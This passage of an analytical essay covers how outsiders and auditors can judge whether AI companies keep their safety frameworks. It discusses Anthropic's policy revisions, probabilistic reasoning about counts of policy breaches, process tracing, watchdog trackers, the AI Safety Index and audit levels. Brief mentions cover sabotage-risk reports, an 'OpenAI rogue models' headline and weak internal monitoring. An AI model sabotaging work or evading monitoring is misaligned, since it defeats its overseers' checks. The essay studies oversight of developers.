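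Anthropic's arrangement partly fits the charge. When it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before the law took effect, the commitment to pause was in its voluntary policy. Two months later, Anthropic removed it from that policy too. A prosecutor might have argued that the voluntary policy was also enforceable, so the removal reduced a possible legal risk. But Anthropic did not mention liability in its published reasons, and Karnofsky had begun arguing for the change months before California passed the law.

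In other ways, Anthropic's legal document is broader. It covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which the risk categories of version 3.0 omit. Anthropic explains in version 3.4 that it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the dangers it considers most important, and to meet wider legal duties elsewhere. The Risk Reports are also evidence against the charge. Williams and Freund think the reports' contents resemble the summaries of internal risk that California requires. Companies may submit those summaries confidentially, but Anthropic publishes its reports, with redactions.

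The prospectus suggests that how much a company discloses depends on the kind of legal duty it is under. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own promises, so it is safer to promise less, whereas securities law encourages fuller disclosure by penalizing the omission of important risks. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a sharp acceleration in its research only afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

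Anthropic's case therefore shows that the law encouraged it to separate its legal promises from its voluntary ones, but not that the law led it to promise less overall. A researcher could test the second claim by listing every measurable promise in both documents before and after January 2026, then comparing the change with changes at developers too small for the law to cover.

### Telling learning from retreat

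Four kinds of evidence can help an outsider decide whether a company has learned something or has escaped a duty.

Weakening a rule is more suspicious if it happens just before the old rule would have applied. Version 2.2 looks bad by this standard because the amendment came eight days before the launch. The timing of version 3.0 is harder to judge. It removed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher two weeks after Anthropic had said that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out. But crossing that threshold would have required only security that Anthropic already had and a written argument about misalignment, and the company had just published a report on sabotage risks. The more demanding requirement was attached to the higher threshold, which Anthropic declared met eight and a half months after the change. The company had openly said that it wanted to restructure the policy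 before reaching that point.

Version 3.0 let Anthropic avoid a pause that might have lasted for years, and left the public with any added risk. The reports and reviews Anthropic took on in return are a much smaller burden. The delay to its next model is better evidence of learning, because Anthropic gave up part of its lead. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

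A good reason for changing a safety policy also implies what the company should do if circumstances change. Anthropic's reason for version 3.0 was that it could not act alone. This implies that it should accept stricter rules when others do, and the policy has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The justification for the 2025 insider amendment implied no such commitment. Calling the amendment "minor" described its size but did not explain why skilled insiders had become less of a threat.

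Outsiders can check some of these commitments more easily than others. The jailbreak goal had a measurable comparison and a date, but the general security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, and Anthropic withholds parts of the roadmap from the public. It is easy to check whether a promised argument has been published, but much harder to judge whether it is sound.

These tests can conflict, as they do for version 3.0, which came with unusually full reasons but moved most of the burden away from the company. What Anthropic does in January 2027 will be a better test than the wording. It is due to finish its system for recording AI development on January 1 and plans to start training its next model that month. If the system is late and training begins anyway, the roadmap will have constrained the company less than the training schedule did.

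## Inferring practice from public evidence

Whatever Anthropic does in January will be one more case, and a single case usually fits several explanations. To tell the explanations apart, an outsider has to decide beforehand what would count for or against each one, then compare many decisions of the same kind, including the uneventful ones.

### From a suspicion to a testable rule

An outsider starts with a specific situation that recurs, such as a test that the policy requires still running a week before an announced launch. This can happen several times a year, and someone has to make a decision each time. A general claim such as "the company is careless" is too broad to test. The outsider then writes at least two rival rules for the situation in Argyris and Schön's form.

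| | Rule 1: follow the policy | Rule 2: keep the date |
|---|---|---|
| Situation S | A required test is unfinished a week before launch | The same |
| Consequence C | Release a model whose severe risks the company has checked | Release the model on the announced day |
| Assumption a | An unfinished test may be about to find a danger | An unfinished test will probably find nothing |
| Action A | Move the launch | Launch, then finish the test or reword the requirement |

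The next step is to list the evidence each rule should produce. If the company follows Rule 1, launch dates should slip when tests run late. If it follows Rule 2, the dates should stay fixed while the tests get shorter, and changes to the policy's wording should cluster just before launches. Under both rules the company launches on time when the tests finish early, so those launches can't show which rule it follows.

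Adding a third rule helps, such as keeping the date unless the company has just had an embarrassing accident. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in would fit that rule as well as they fit Rule 1, and someone comparing only two rules would miss this.

An outsider's prediction is more credible if it was published before the event. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, wrote that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Nineteen months later Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so they deserve credit for the forecast, but they set no date and no measure of inconvenience, which makes it hard to prove wrong. After the July 2026 break-in, Nathan Calvin of Encode asked a narrower question in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), which outsiders can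 check against OpenAI's later conduct. He asked whether OpenAI planned to have safeguards that met the Critical standard before it went further.

Before collecting cases, the outsider should choose which releases to examine, for example every model the company released in 2025 and 2026. For each release, the outsider then records the commitment as kept, failed or unclear. The outsider should also decide in advance how to handle disputed readings of the policy, for example by counting twice, first with only clear breaches and then with disputed ones added. If the two counts support different rules, the conclusion depends on how one reads the policy. To catch cases where the company rewrote its policy shortly before a release, the outsider can also judge each release against the text that applied three months earlier.

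### Evidence and who chose to reveal it

The table ranks seven kinds of public evidence by how much an outsider can learn from them about why a company made a decision, and by how little control the company had over the evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who chose to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Court filings and testimony | The reasons people gave at the time, or give under oath | A court or an opponent, though lawyers pick the extracts |
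| Leaked documents | The same, usually with less context | An insider, often an unhappy one |
| Release dates | The order in which things happened | Nobody, since customers can see a launch |
| Policy change logs | Which text applied on a given day | The company, though others may have kept old copies |
| System cards | Which tests the company ran, and any gaps it admits | The company |
| Resignations | That someone objected enough to leave | The person who left |
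| Job postings | Work the company intends to do | The company, while promoting itself |

This ordering of evidence is a starting point, because the best evidence depends on the question. A leaked email can reveal why executives refused better monitoring, as one from OpenAI did. But the leaker decides what to pass on, and may share a damaging message while leaving out many reassuring ones.

Public dates are better evidence of a missing system card than a leak. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) could show without an inside source that the model was available with no card. Google had called the card "forthcoming" on 2 April but still had not published it a week later.

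Change logs show what a company's promise was at a given time, which people who accuse it of breaking that promise often don't check. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of the company's framework, dated from May 2024 to April 2026. Version 3.0 therefore applied when Google updated Deep Think in February 2026, and a critic who quoted version 3.1 against that launch would be using the wrong text.

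System cards generally rank fairly low as evidence, but individual sentences in them can be excellent. Any company will write that its model is safe. OpenAI had much less to gain from admitting in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that its internal monitoring had weaknesses, although the admission does protect it against a charge of misleading the public. Holden Karnofsky makes a similar admission in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, taking "significant responsibility" for a change he expected to upset people.

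Resignations are hard to weigh without knowing how often people usually leave, and how many leave without saying so publicly. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within the same week in February. A resignation letter that names a decision and a date is more useful than one about the direction of the industry. Job postings are even weaker evidence, because a company advertising for ten evaluators may be expanding its testing or just replacing people who left.

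Outsiders can also produce evidence that no company chose to release. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that repeatedly checks what models refuse to write about more than 400 social issues. They ran it on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, OpenAI's moderation tool and DeepSeek, and found it could detect policy changes the companies had not announced. The same approach might catch a developer loosening a misuse filter after launch, but outsiders cannot test a model that only employees use.

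The absence of a document or record is sometimes evidence in itself. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide from a British centre for research on higher education, borrows the example of feeling for change in a pocket. If the hand finds nothing, the pocket is almost certainly empty, because coins would be hard to miss. A missing system card is similarly strong evidence that none was published, because the company would have put it where people could find it. A missing record of an argument between testers and executives means very little, because outsiders would not expect to see one even if they had argued.

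A team led by Cambridge researchers examined 30 leading AI agents and found formal safety and evaluation documents for only four, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. This result is strong evidence about what developers publish but weaker evidence about what they test.

### Hoops, smoking guns and straws in the wind

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to work out why a particular event happened. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) explains the method's tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze". Someone drugs a stable boy, a racehorse disappears in the night, and its trainer, John Straker, is found dead with his skull shattered. The obvious suspect is Fitzroy Simpson, who had been hanging around the stable for inside information.

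A hypothesis that fails a hoop test is ruled out. The drug was in the boy's curry, and only someone in Straker's household could have put curry in the dish to hide it. Simpson did not belong to the household, so the hypothesis that he was the killer fails. Passing a hoop test proves little, however. Simpson carried a possible murder weapon, but that was not enough to convict him.

One hypothesis might be that a company launched before finishing a test because it prioritized the launch date. If so, the executives who approved the launch must have known the test was unfinished. Emails showing that they believed it was complete would refute the hypothesis. Evidence that they knew would be consistent with it, but also with their having honestly considered the test pointless.

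Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a hypothesis, but failing one weakens it only slightly. Searchers found an unusual surgical knife with Straker's body, which suggests that he meant to injure the horse. At the company, the equivalent would be a message from launch week in which an executive accepts that the safety test matters but refuses to wait for it. Not finding such a message would do little to clear the executive, because people seldom write these things down.

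Straw-in-the-wind evidence shifts the balance between explanations only slightly. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze," the stable dog's silence suggests that it knew the night visitor, possibly the trainer, John Straker, but does not establish who came. A safety researcher's resignation the week after a launch is evidence of this kind.

To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose a hoop test looks for a clue that would turn up 95% of the time if the hypothesis were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Finding the clue favours the hypothesis by only 1.6 to 1 (0.95 ÷ 0.60), but failing to find it counts against the hypothesis by 8 to 1 (0.40 ÷ 0.05). A smoking-gun test might look for a clue that would turn up 20% of the time if the hypothesis were true and 1% of the time if it were false. Finding that clue favours the hypothesis by 20 to 1, while failing to find it counts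 against the hypothesis by only about 1.2 to 1.

These ratios depend on what the investigator already knows. Collier notes that if the knife was only somewhat unusual, Straker might have had it by coincidence, and it would be a straw in the wind rather than a smoking gun. An executive's message that "the date can't move" might likewise refer to a conference hall booking.

A doubly decisive test would confirm one explanation and eliminate the others. One clue can rarely do this, but several together sometimes can. Holmes ruled out Simpson, and Straker could not have dealt such a blow to his own head. Several weaker clues pointed to the only suspect left, the horse, which had kicked Straker. Elimination requires a complete list of suspects, and outsiders seldom have one for a company's motives. Collier adds in a 2019 note to the article that rival explanations can both be true. An executive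 may doubt the value of a safety test and also want to keep the release date.

When there is little direct evidence of a decision, its side effects can help reveal it. Holmes inferred from some lame sheep that Straker had practised his operation on them. If a launch date governs a company's testing, outside testers might find, for instance, that their access always ends the same number of days before launch, however much work remains.

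OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra counts against a simple version of Rule 2. A critic could amend the rule to fit this case, so that the launch date takes priority unless customers would dislike the model. TASO advises that the larger such a change is, the more important it becomes to find new evidence to test it on, since otherwise one can explain away every awkward fact.

### Three failures in how many releases?

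Suppose a company's policy requires a safety test before each release, and the company has made 30 releases. Under Rule 1, the company tries to follow the policy but fails in 5% of releases through ordinary mistakes. Under Rule 2, it puts the launch date ahead of the test, but fails in only 30% of releases because many tests finish on time anyway. A watchdog has found three failures.

The watchdog does not know these rates. It judges each failure to be three times as likely under Rule 2, multiplies 3 × 3 × 3, and announces odds of 27 to 1 for Rule 2. With the true rates, each failure is six times as likely under Rule 2 (0.30 ÷ 0.05), so the same method would give odds of 216 to 1 (6 × 6 × 6).

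Either figure measures only the strength of the new evidence. If the watchdog's 27 were accurate, an observer who had thought Rule 1 three times as likely as Rule 2 would now think Rule 2 nine times as likely as Rule 1. But the 27 can't be taken at face value, because it leaves out all the releases that the watchdog did not mention.

Suppose the watchdog searched the 30 releases for failures and would have published its accusation whenever it found three. The relevant question is then how often 30 releases would contain at least three failures under each rule. If every release fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k failures in n releases is:

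P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The part in square brackets is the number of different sets of k releases that could be the failures. Thirty releases contain 435 possible pairs, so the chance of exactly two failures under Rule 1 is 435 × 0.05² × 0.95²⁸, or 0.259. The chance of at least three failures is 1 minus the chances of none, one and two.

| Failures in 30 releases | Rule 1 (5%) | Rule 2 (30%) |
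|---|---|---|
| None | 0.215 | 0.00002 |
| One | 0.339 | 0.0003 |
| Two | 0.259 | 0.0018 |
| At least three | 0.188 | 0.998 |
| Exactly three | 0.127 | 0.0072 |

A company that honestly tries to follow its policy would still have at least three failures about 19% of the time. Dividing 0.998 by 0.188 gives odds of about 5 to 1 for Rule 2, which is much weaker evidence than 27 to 1.

Now suppose the watchdog checked all 30 releases thoroughly and found that exactly three had failed. Three releases can be chosen from 30 in 4,060 ways. Under Rule 1, the chance of this result is 4,060 × 0.05³ × 0.95²⁷, or 0.127. Under Rule 2, it is 4,060 × 0.30³ × 0.70²⁷, or 0.0072. The odds are now about 18 to 1 for Rule 1.

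The reversal occurs because three failures in 30 releases is a small number for a company that puts the date first. On average, Rule 1 would produce 1.5 failures and Rule 2 would produce nine. Each clean release is 1.36 times as likely under Rule 1 (0.95 ÷ 0.70). One clean release is weak evidence, but 27 of them together favor Rule 1 by about 3,800 to 1, which outweighs the 216 to 1 in favor of Rule 2 from the three failures.

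The same three failures can therefore favour either rule, depending on how many releases the watchdog checked. If it checked 10, the odds are 25 to 1 for Rule 2. At 20 they are about even, and at 30 they strongly favour Rule 1. A list of failures doesn't show which rule is more likely unless it also gives the number of releases examined.

The result also depends on the assumed rates. If Rule 2 produced failures in only 15% of releases, each failure would be exactly three times as likely under Rule 2, as the watchdog supposed. Three failures in 30 releases would then favour Rule 2 by only 1.3 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

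### Open companies and repeated failures

The calculation assumed that checking a release would reveal any failure, but checks from outside often miss failures. If outsiders can detect only half of all failures, the visible rates are 2.5% under Rule 1 and 15% under Rule 2. Three visible failures among 30 releases then favour Rule 2 by about 5 to 1, whereas the same result favoured Rule 1 by 18 to 1 when every failure was assumed to be visible. A release should count as clean only if the outsider would have noticed a failure.

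Uneven visibility also distorts comparisons between companies. Over 30 releases, an open company that follows Rule 1 and reports every failure would show 1.5 failures on average. A secretive company that follows Rule 2 would average nine, but if outsiders detected only one in ten, its public record would show 0.9 and look better than the open company's.

*Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes Calvin, who could not find a system card for the updated Deep Think and complained that companies which disclose risks face scrutiny while those that do nothing "get a free pass". Anthropic, for example, reported four of its own shortfalls from 2024, but a less candid company could have had the same four and reported none. A fairer comparison would use only duties that outsiders can check at every company, such as publishing a system card by launch day, and would count self-reported failures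 separately.

Another drawback of a list of broken promises is that a company can stay off it by promising nothing. A grid would reduce this advantage. It could have a row for each useful precaution and show whether a company never promised it, promised it but didn't do it, or did it. Companies that make vague promises would still be hard to classify.

Failures can also share a cause. OpenAI released three models in 2026 without assigning them risk tiers, but it may have made one decision about tiers and applied it three times. At the invented rates, counting the releases as three independent failures would give odds of 216 to 1, while counting them as one would give 6 to 1. Clean results can share a cause too. If the invented company's 30 releases came from ten model families, each tested once, and one family failed, the odds for Rule 1 would be 2.6 to 1 instead of 18 to 1.

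News coverage can also make one allegation look like several. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law GPT-5.3-Codex AI model watchdog claims* (2026) and the account on the Midas Project's own tracker both rest on the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's documents, so a reader who finds the accusation in both places has found only one argument for it.

### Occasions when the rule was expensive

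Following a safety policy usually doesn't disrupt a company's plans. The test finishes early, the model passes, and the launch goes ahead on schedule. A company that cared only about its launch dates would also comply in these cases, so a long record of easy compliance is weak evidence of what a company would do under pressure.

The invented company's 30% failure rate under Rule 2 was an average. Suppose that following the policy would have delayed ten of the 30 launches and imposed no burden on the other 20. Under Rule 2, the company fails to follow the policy in 80% of the launches it would have delayed and, through ordinary mistakes, in 5% of the others. That makes eight failures plus one, or nine in 30, which is 30%. Under Rule 1, it fails in 5% of both kinds.

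An easy release now gives no evidence for either rule, because both lead to the same failure rate. When the policy is hard to follow, compliance favours Rule 1 by 4.75 to 1 (0.95 ÷ 0.20), and failure favours Rule 2 by 16 to 1 (0.80 ÷ 0.05).

If the three failures were among ten costly releases, the company accepted delays in the other seven, and the odds are about 13 to 1 in favor of Rule 1. If only four of the 30 releases were costly and the company failed in three of them, the odds are about 860 to 1 in favor of Rule 2. In both cases, the company could truthfully say that it followed its policy in 90% of releases.

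An outsider should use what people knew before the decision to judge how much following the policy would burden the company. Useful signs include a date already promised to customers, a rival's imminent launch, and a safeguard the company had not yet built. Choosing cases afterwards, because a failure made the news, again leaves out the cases that drew no attention, so the outsider can't tell how often companies fail to follow their policies.

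Even careful observers will miss some of the best evidence in a company's favour. A failure may produce a complaint or an accident, but outsiders can't see a company delay an unannounced launch by two weeks. The public knows about Anthropic's six-week delay because Dario Amodei announced it. Announcements only partly solve this problem, since companies can choose to publicize the delays that flatter them and may describe a commercial delay as a safety measure.

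### The Midas Project's Watchtower

The best-known attempt to collect such cases continuously is Watchtower, the Midas Project's website, which records violations of AI companies' safety policies and changes to them. Gallagher sorts its recent cases into three groups, with these main examples: evading the rules (the GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think disputes), ignoring them (xAI's limit on lying) and changing them (Anthropic's revised policy). She concludes that commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model.

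Watchtower compares what a company did with the wording of a particular policy, asks the company to respond and publishes the reply. It also tracks revisions, which are easy to forget once a new text replaces the old one. This method works well for establishing that a single failure took place, as in the xAI case.

A collection of failures is not enough to support Gallagher's general conclusion. She is right to ask what happens when a commitment conflicts with a launch, because that is when keeping it is hardest. But she does not count how many such conflicts there were or how often the company kept its commitment. Her four troubling cases could come from five conflicts or from fifty. They do refute the idea that companies always keep their commitments, since one clear breach is enough to do that.

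The categories also assume part of the conclusion. "Evading" implies a motive, but both cases under that heading rest on disputed interpretations. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google did not think the updated Deep Think's extra capability triggered its framework's requirements. That position may be wrong, but a company could hold it sincerely. A neutral label would avoid implying a motive that needs separate evidence.

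The Midas Project describes its work as monitoring technology companies, countering "corporate propaganda" and raising awareness of corner-cutting. Such a group is unlikely to look as hard for kept promises as for broken ones. Its accusations are often easy to check because it quotes public documents, so this bias matters more for which cases it selects than for any single case.

The Midas Project has used a fixed list before. In February 2025 it graded all sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments, and the highest grade was a B-. Because the list was complete, readers could see how common shortfalls were. But that exercise compared companies at one deadline, and a tracker of releases would need a complete list of each company's launches.

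### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades a fixed set of companies on the same subjects. The summer 2026 edition, the fourth, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from dangerous-capability tests to protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas they knew, using absolute standards and their own weights. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

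| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also raises a company's score directly, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators and the replies give reviewers more to credit. On a list of failures, by contrast, openness tends to make a company look worse. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 apart, so answering the survey could by itself explain their order.

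The finding most relevant to practice is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. Reporting this as four out of nine companies would understate it, because Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework and so had no such pledge to weaken. Outsiders can confirm the changes by comparing the old and new texts, but these changes do not show whether any of the four companies would have paused under the old wording.

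The Future of Life Institute also reports that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This comes close to Argyris and Schön's distinction, but the Index grades whole areas of activity rather than tracking repeated decisions in which two rules would lead to different actions. A company can also take a danger seriously and still oppose a particular bill.

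The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume their official documents are truthful. It left out spending on model-weight security because companies rarely disclose it. It also warns that by focusing on documented practices, it may undervalue safety culture, which makes up much of a theory-in-use.

A small change in grade between editions may not reflect a change in a company's practice. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but the new edition added one reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and either addition could have moved the average slightly. The evidence also predates the Hugging Face break-in, the pauses that followed and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so the grades cannot reflect some of the year's most informative decisions.

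Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel had publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the Codex case. A bad grade from the panel and a complaint from Encode are therefore not fully independent. This does not make the grades wrong, and critics of AI companies are often the people who know their policies best.

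Mistral objected that the Index penalizes companies that release their model weights. It argued that releasing weights lets customers add the safety controls they need and lets anyone examine the model. The objection has some merit for indicators such as whether a company stops users from removing safeguards, which is very hard once users have the weights. But releasing weights does not prevent a company from publishing a full safety framework, which Mistral had not done.

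The review that NPR stations reported on in July 2026 is the same Index. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) introduces an interview about it with Ina Fried of Axios on *Here & Now*, so the broadcast, the Axios article and the Index amount to one assessment. WBUR's summary says the companies "quietly" backed away from their protocols. That word does not fit Anthropic, which announced its largest change and published its reasons.

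The Index also takes its safety-framework indicators, and much of the evidence behind them, from the nonprofit SaferAI, and it uses AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. Sharing sources saves work and keeps definitions consistent, but an error in one source could appear in several rankings, so agreement between trackers is stronger evidence when each has collected its own cases.

The worked example calls for a table of every release by one company, showing which duties applied, how burdensome compliance would have been, and whether the company complied. Neither Watchtower nor the Index supplies one. Outsiders could fill in launch dates, card dates and policy versions for most major releases of 2026. They would have to mark many entries for testing time and internal approval "unclear", because companies rarely publish either.

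## Auditing with access to the company

An auditor working inside the company could fill in many of the entries that outsiders have to mark "unclear". *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists what a reviewer might ask for, including board minutes, approval emails, system logs and staff interviews. Outsiders can see a model's launch date, but an auditor could also learn that the last safety test finished that morning, that a tester had asked for two more days, and who refused. The auditor could also count the launches that the company postponed without announcing it.

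### Testing, compliance and adequacy

People use the word "audit" for three different jobs. The invented cybersecurity rule from earlier helps show how they differ. Under that rule, if a model breaks into more than 5 of 20 practice networks, the company must not release it until its misuse filter stops at least 95 of 100 attack requests.

| Job | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | How many networks can it break into? | Seven |
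| Checking compliance | Did the company hold the model back until the filter stopped 95 requests? | Yes |
| Judging adequacy | Is a filter that stops 95 of 100 requests strict enough? | No, because an attacker can keep trying |

Most outside work so far has been testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators paid comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk. The researchers knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

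METR has gone further by judging a company's arguments. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected that the sample was small and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It judged the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence, including its own tests, supported it.

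Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted report for an earlier review of the same model's sabotage risks. METR reviewed both the February version and a revised one from March, so readers can compare its opinions of the two. Neither review checked whether Anthropic's staff had followed the company's release procedure.

### Choosing releases and tracing decisions

To check what a company does in practice, an auditor needs a complete list of its releases, including internal models and postponed or cancelled launches. The company would supply the list, and the auditor would compare it with the compute records. The company would have to explain any large training run in the records whose model is not on the list. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a well-controlled flagship product and misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

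A small random sample can easily miss failures. Suppose a company broke a rule in 3 of 30 releases. An auditor who picks ten at random has a 28% chance of missing all three, and one who picks twenty has a 3% chance. An auditor would do better to examine every release in which following the rule was burdensome, plus a random sample of the others. The auditor should choose the releases, and should have the company preserve all its records before announcing which ones were chosen.

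For each release, the auditor traces every applicable rule to a dated decision and identifies who made it and which results that person had at the time. The auditor then looks for records that contradict the official account. Compute logs can show when a test ran and on which version of the model. The full test records may contain bad results that the company left out of the system card. Written waivers show when someone approved an exception, and messages may show why. If a company has no waivers in 30 releases, it may never have needed one, or its staff may make exceptions without recording them.

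The auditor also checks whether a rule has ever delayed a launch, by comparing the launch dates in old project plans with the actual ones and reading the reasons for each change. A rule that has never delayed a launch may be easy to meet. But if tests often ran late and the launch date still never moved, staff have probably been finding ways around the rule.

### One rule from text to verdict

Homewood and colleagues suggest turning a broad commitment into "controls", specific measures that a reviewer can mark as implemented or not. The cybersecurity rule is fairly precise, but it still needs several controls. In the original example, the developer delayed the launch for two weeks to raise the filter's score from 90 to 97. Anyone who read the system card would conclude that the company had kept its promise.

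Now suppose an auditor finds these records for the launch on Thursday 21 May:

| Control | What the records show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff tested the final model on all 20 networks | Twenty runs on the version that customers received | Met |
| The filter stopped at least 95 of 100 requests | A score of 97 on 18 May | Met |
| The company released the filter it had tested | An engineer loosened the filter on 20 May, after trial customers complained that it blocked harmless requests | Not met |
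| An executive approved the release after seeing the final results | Approval on 19 May, before the change | Not met |
| Someone signed a waiver for any exception | No waiver on file | Not met |

The auditor also finds a message from 20 May in which the engineer asked whether to repeat the filter test, which takes two days. The release manager replied that they would do it after the launch. On 26 May staff ran the same 100 requests again, and the released filter stopped only 93. They restored the old settings on 28 May.

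The verdict is that the company breached the rule for seven days. The company could argue that its filter had stopped 97 requests before the release, but the rule can't reasonably be read to allow testing one filter and releasing another. The number in the system card was accurate for the tested filter, which customers never had. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift", in which a system changes after its evaluation and the old result no longer applies.

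The auditor can then ask which rule the staff were following. The staff had accepted a two-week delay to raise the score from 90 to 97, so the threshold affected their decisions, but they would not accept two more days to check that the score still held. This suggests an unwritten rule, "do not launch without a passing result on file", which is weaker than the published one.

Auditors can test that hypothesis against other releases. Suppose staff changed the filter after testing it in eight of the sampled releases. If they repeated the test in only one of the eight, the unwritten rule explains their conduct well. If they repeated it in seven, the May launch was probably a lapse.

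### What people said and what they thought

Messages seldom contain everything that influenced a decision. Argyris and Schön used a two-column case method to bring out the rest. A person chooses a difficult conversation and describes what they hoped to achieve. They write what people said in the right-hand column and what they thought or felt but did not say in the left. Readers then look for how the unspoken reasoning shaped the conversation.

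An auditor could ask each release manager for a case about a time when someone proposed more testing. The manager of the May launch might write:

| What I thought and did not say | What we said |
|---|---|
| She is right, but a rerun means missing tomorrow's launch, and I promised the sales team that date. | The engineer asked whether to repeat the filter test, and I thanked her for raising it. |
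| If I ask how bad it could be, she will put the answer in writing. | I asked whether the change was small, and she thought it probably was. |
| Nobody reopens an approval the day before a launch. | I said we would repeat the test next week. |

The manager sounds polite and reasonable in the right-hand column. The left-hand column adds the promise to the sales team and the wish to avoid a written record. The last thought is the most useful because it describes what people at the company normally do. If several managers independently write something similar, the auditor has good reason to check how often anyone has reopened an approval.

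The auditor could use these cases to form hypotheses, but should not base a verdict on them alone. People write them from memory, and Argyris and Schön distrusted explanations given after the fact. The auditor can check the right-hand column against messages and minutes, but usually has no independent record of what the person was thinking. Two readers could interpret the cases separately, without knowing which releases had problems, so that they do not simply find what they expect.

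Managers also have reasons to write something harmless. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may withhold information from reviewers because they fear retaliation, want to protect their pay or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys of Boeing employees who certified aircraft parts on behalf of the US aviation regulator, in which 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. OpenAI fired the employee who had been METR's technical contact, which could make his former colleagues more guarded, whatever the company's reason.

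A candid left-hand column could also become evidence in court. If a review shows that staff knew of a possible harm and did nothing, it may help a plaintiff prove negligence. Homewood and colleagues point out that a law firm could conduct the review under attorney-client privilege, which can protect its findings. But privilege would also make it easier for the company to keep bad findings from the public. A reasonable compromise might be for the auditor to keep the original cases, remove the names and publish only the patterns.

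### How much an audit can establish

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched the nonprofit AVERI in January 2026 to promote audits of frontier developers. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as an action-oriented think tank that plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become the industry's auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he wrote with researchers from many other organizations, sets out four levels of assurance.

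| Level | Length | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Several months or more | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
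| 3 | Several years | Most concealment and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

The audit of the May launch would need at least Level 2. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI generally and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected Level 2 to become possible by the middle of the year, but thought Levels 3 and 4 needed more research.

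At Level 2, an auditor could use compute records to confirm that a particular test ran, but would probably have to trust the company that the records were complete. The records could therefore more easily support a finding that staff tested the wrong filter than a finding that the company had trained no secret model.

The largest developers could easily afford Level 2 audits. Ten a year, at $1 million each, would cost 0.02% of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. A small developer might find even one too expensive.

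Homewood and colleagues propose a narrower, regular review of whether a company follows its own safety framework. In their middle option, a large accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm would jointly conduct the review every year, since accountants know how to check compliance and evaluators understand the models. If the company failed in a few key areas, it would delay certain actions until it had fixed the problem. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

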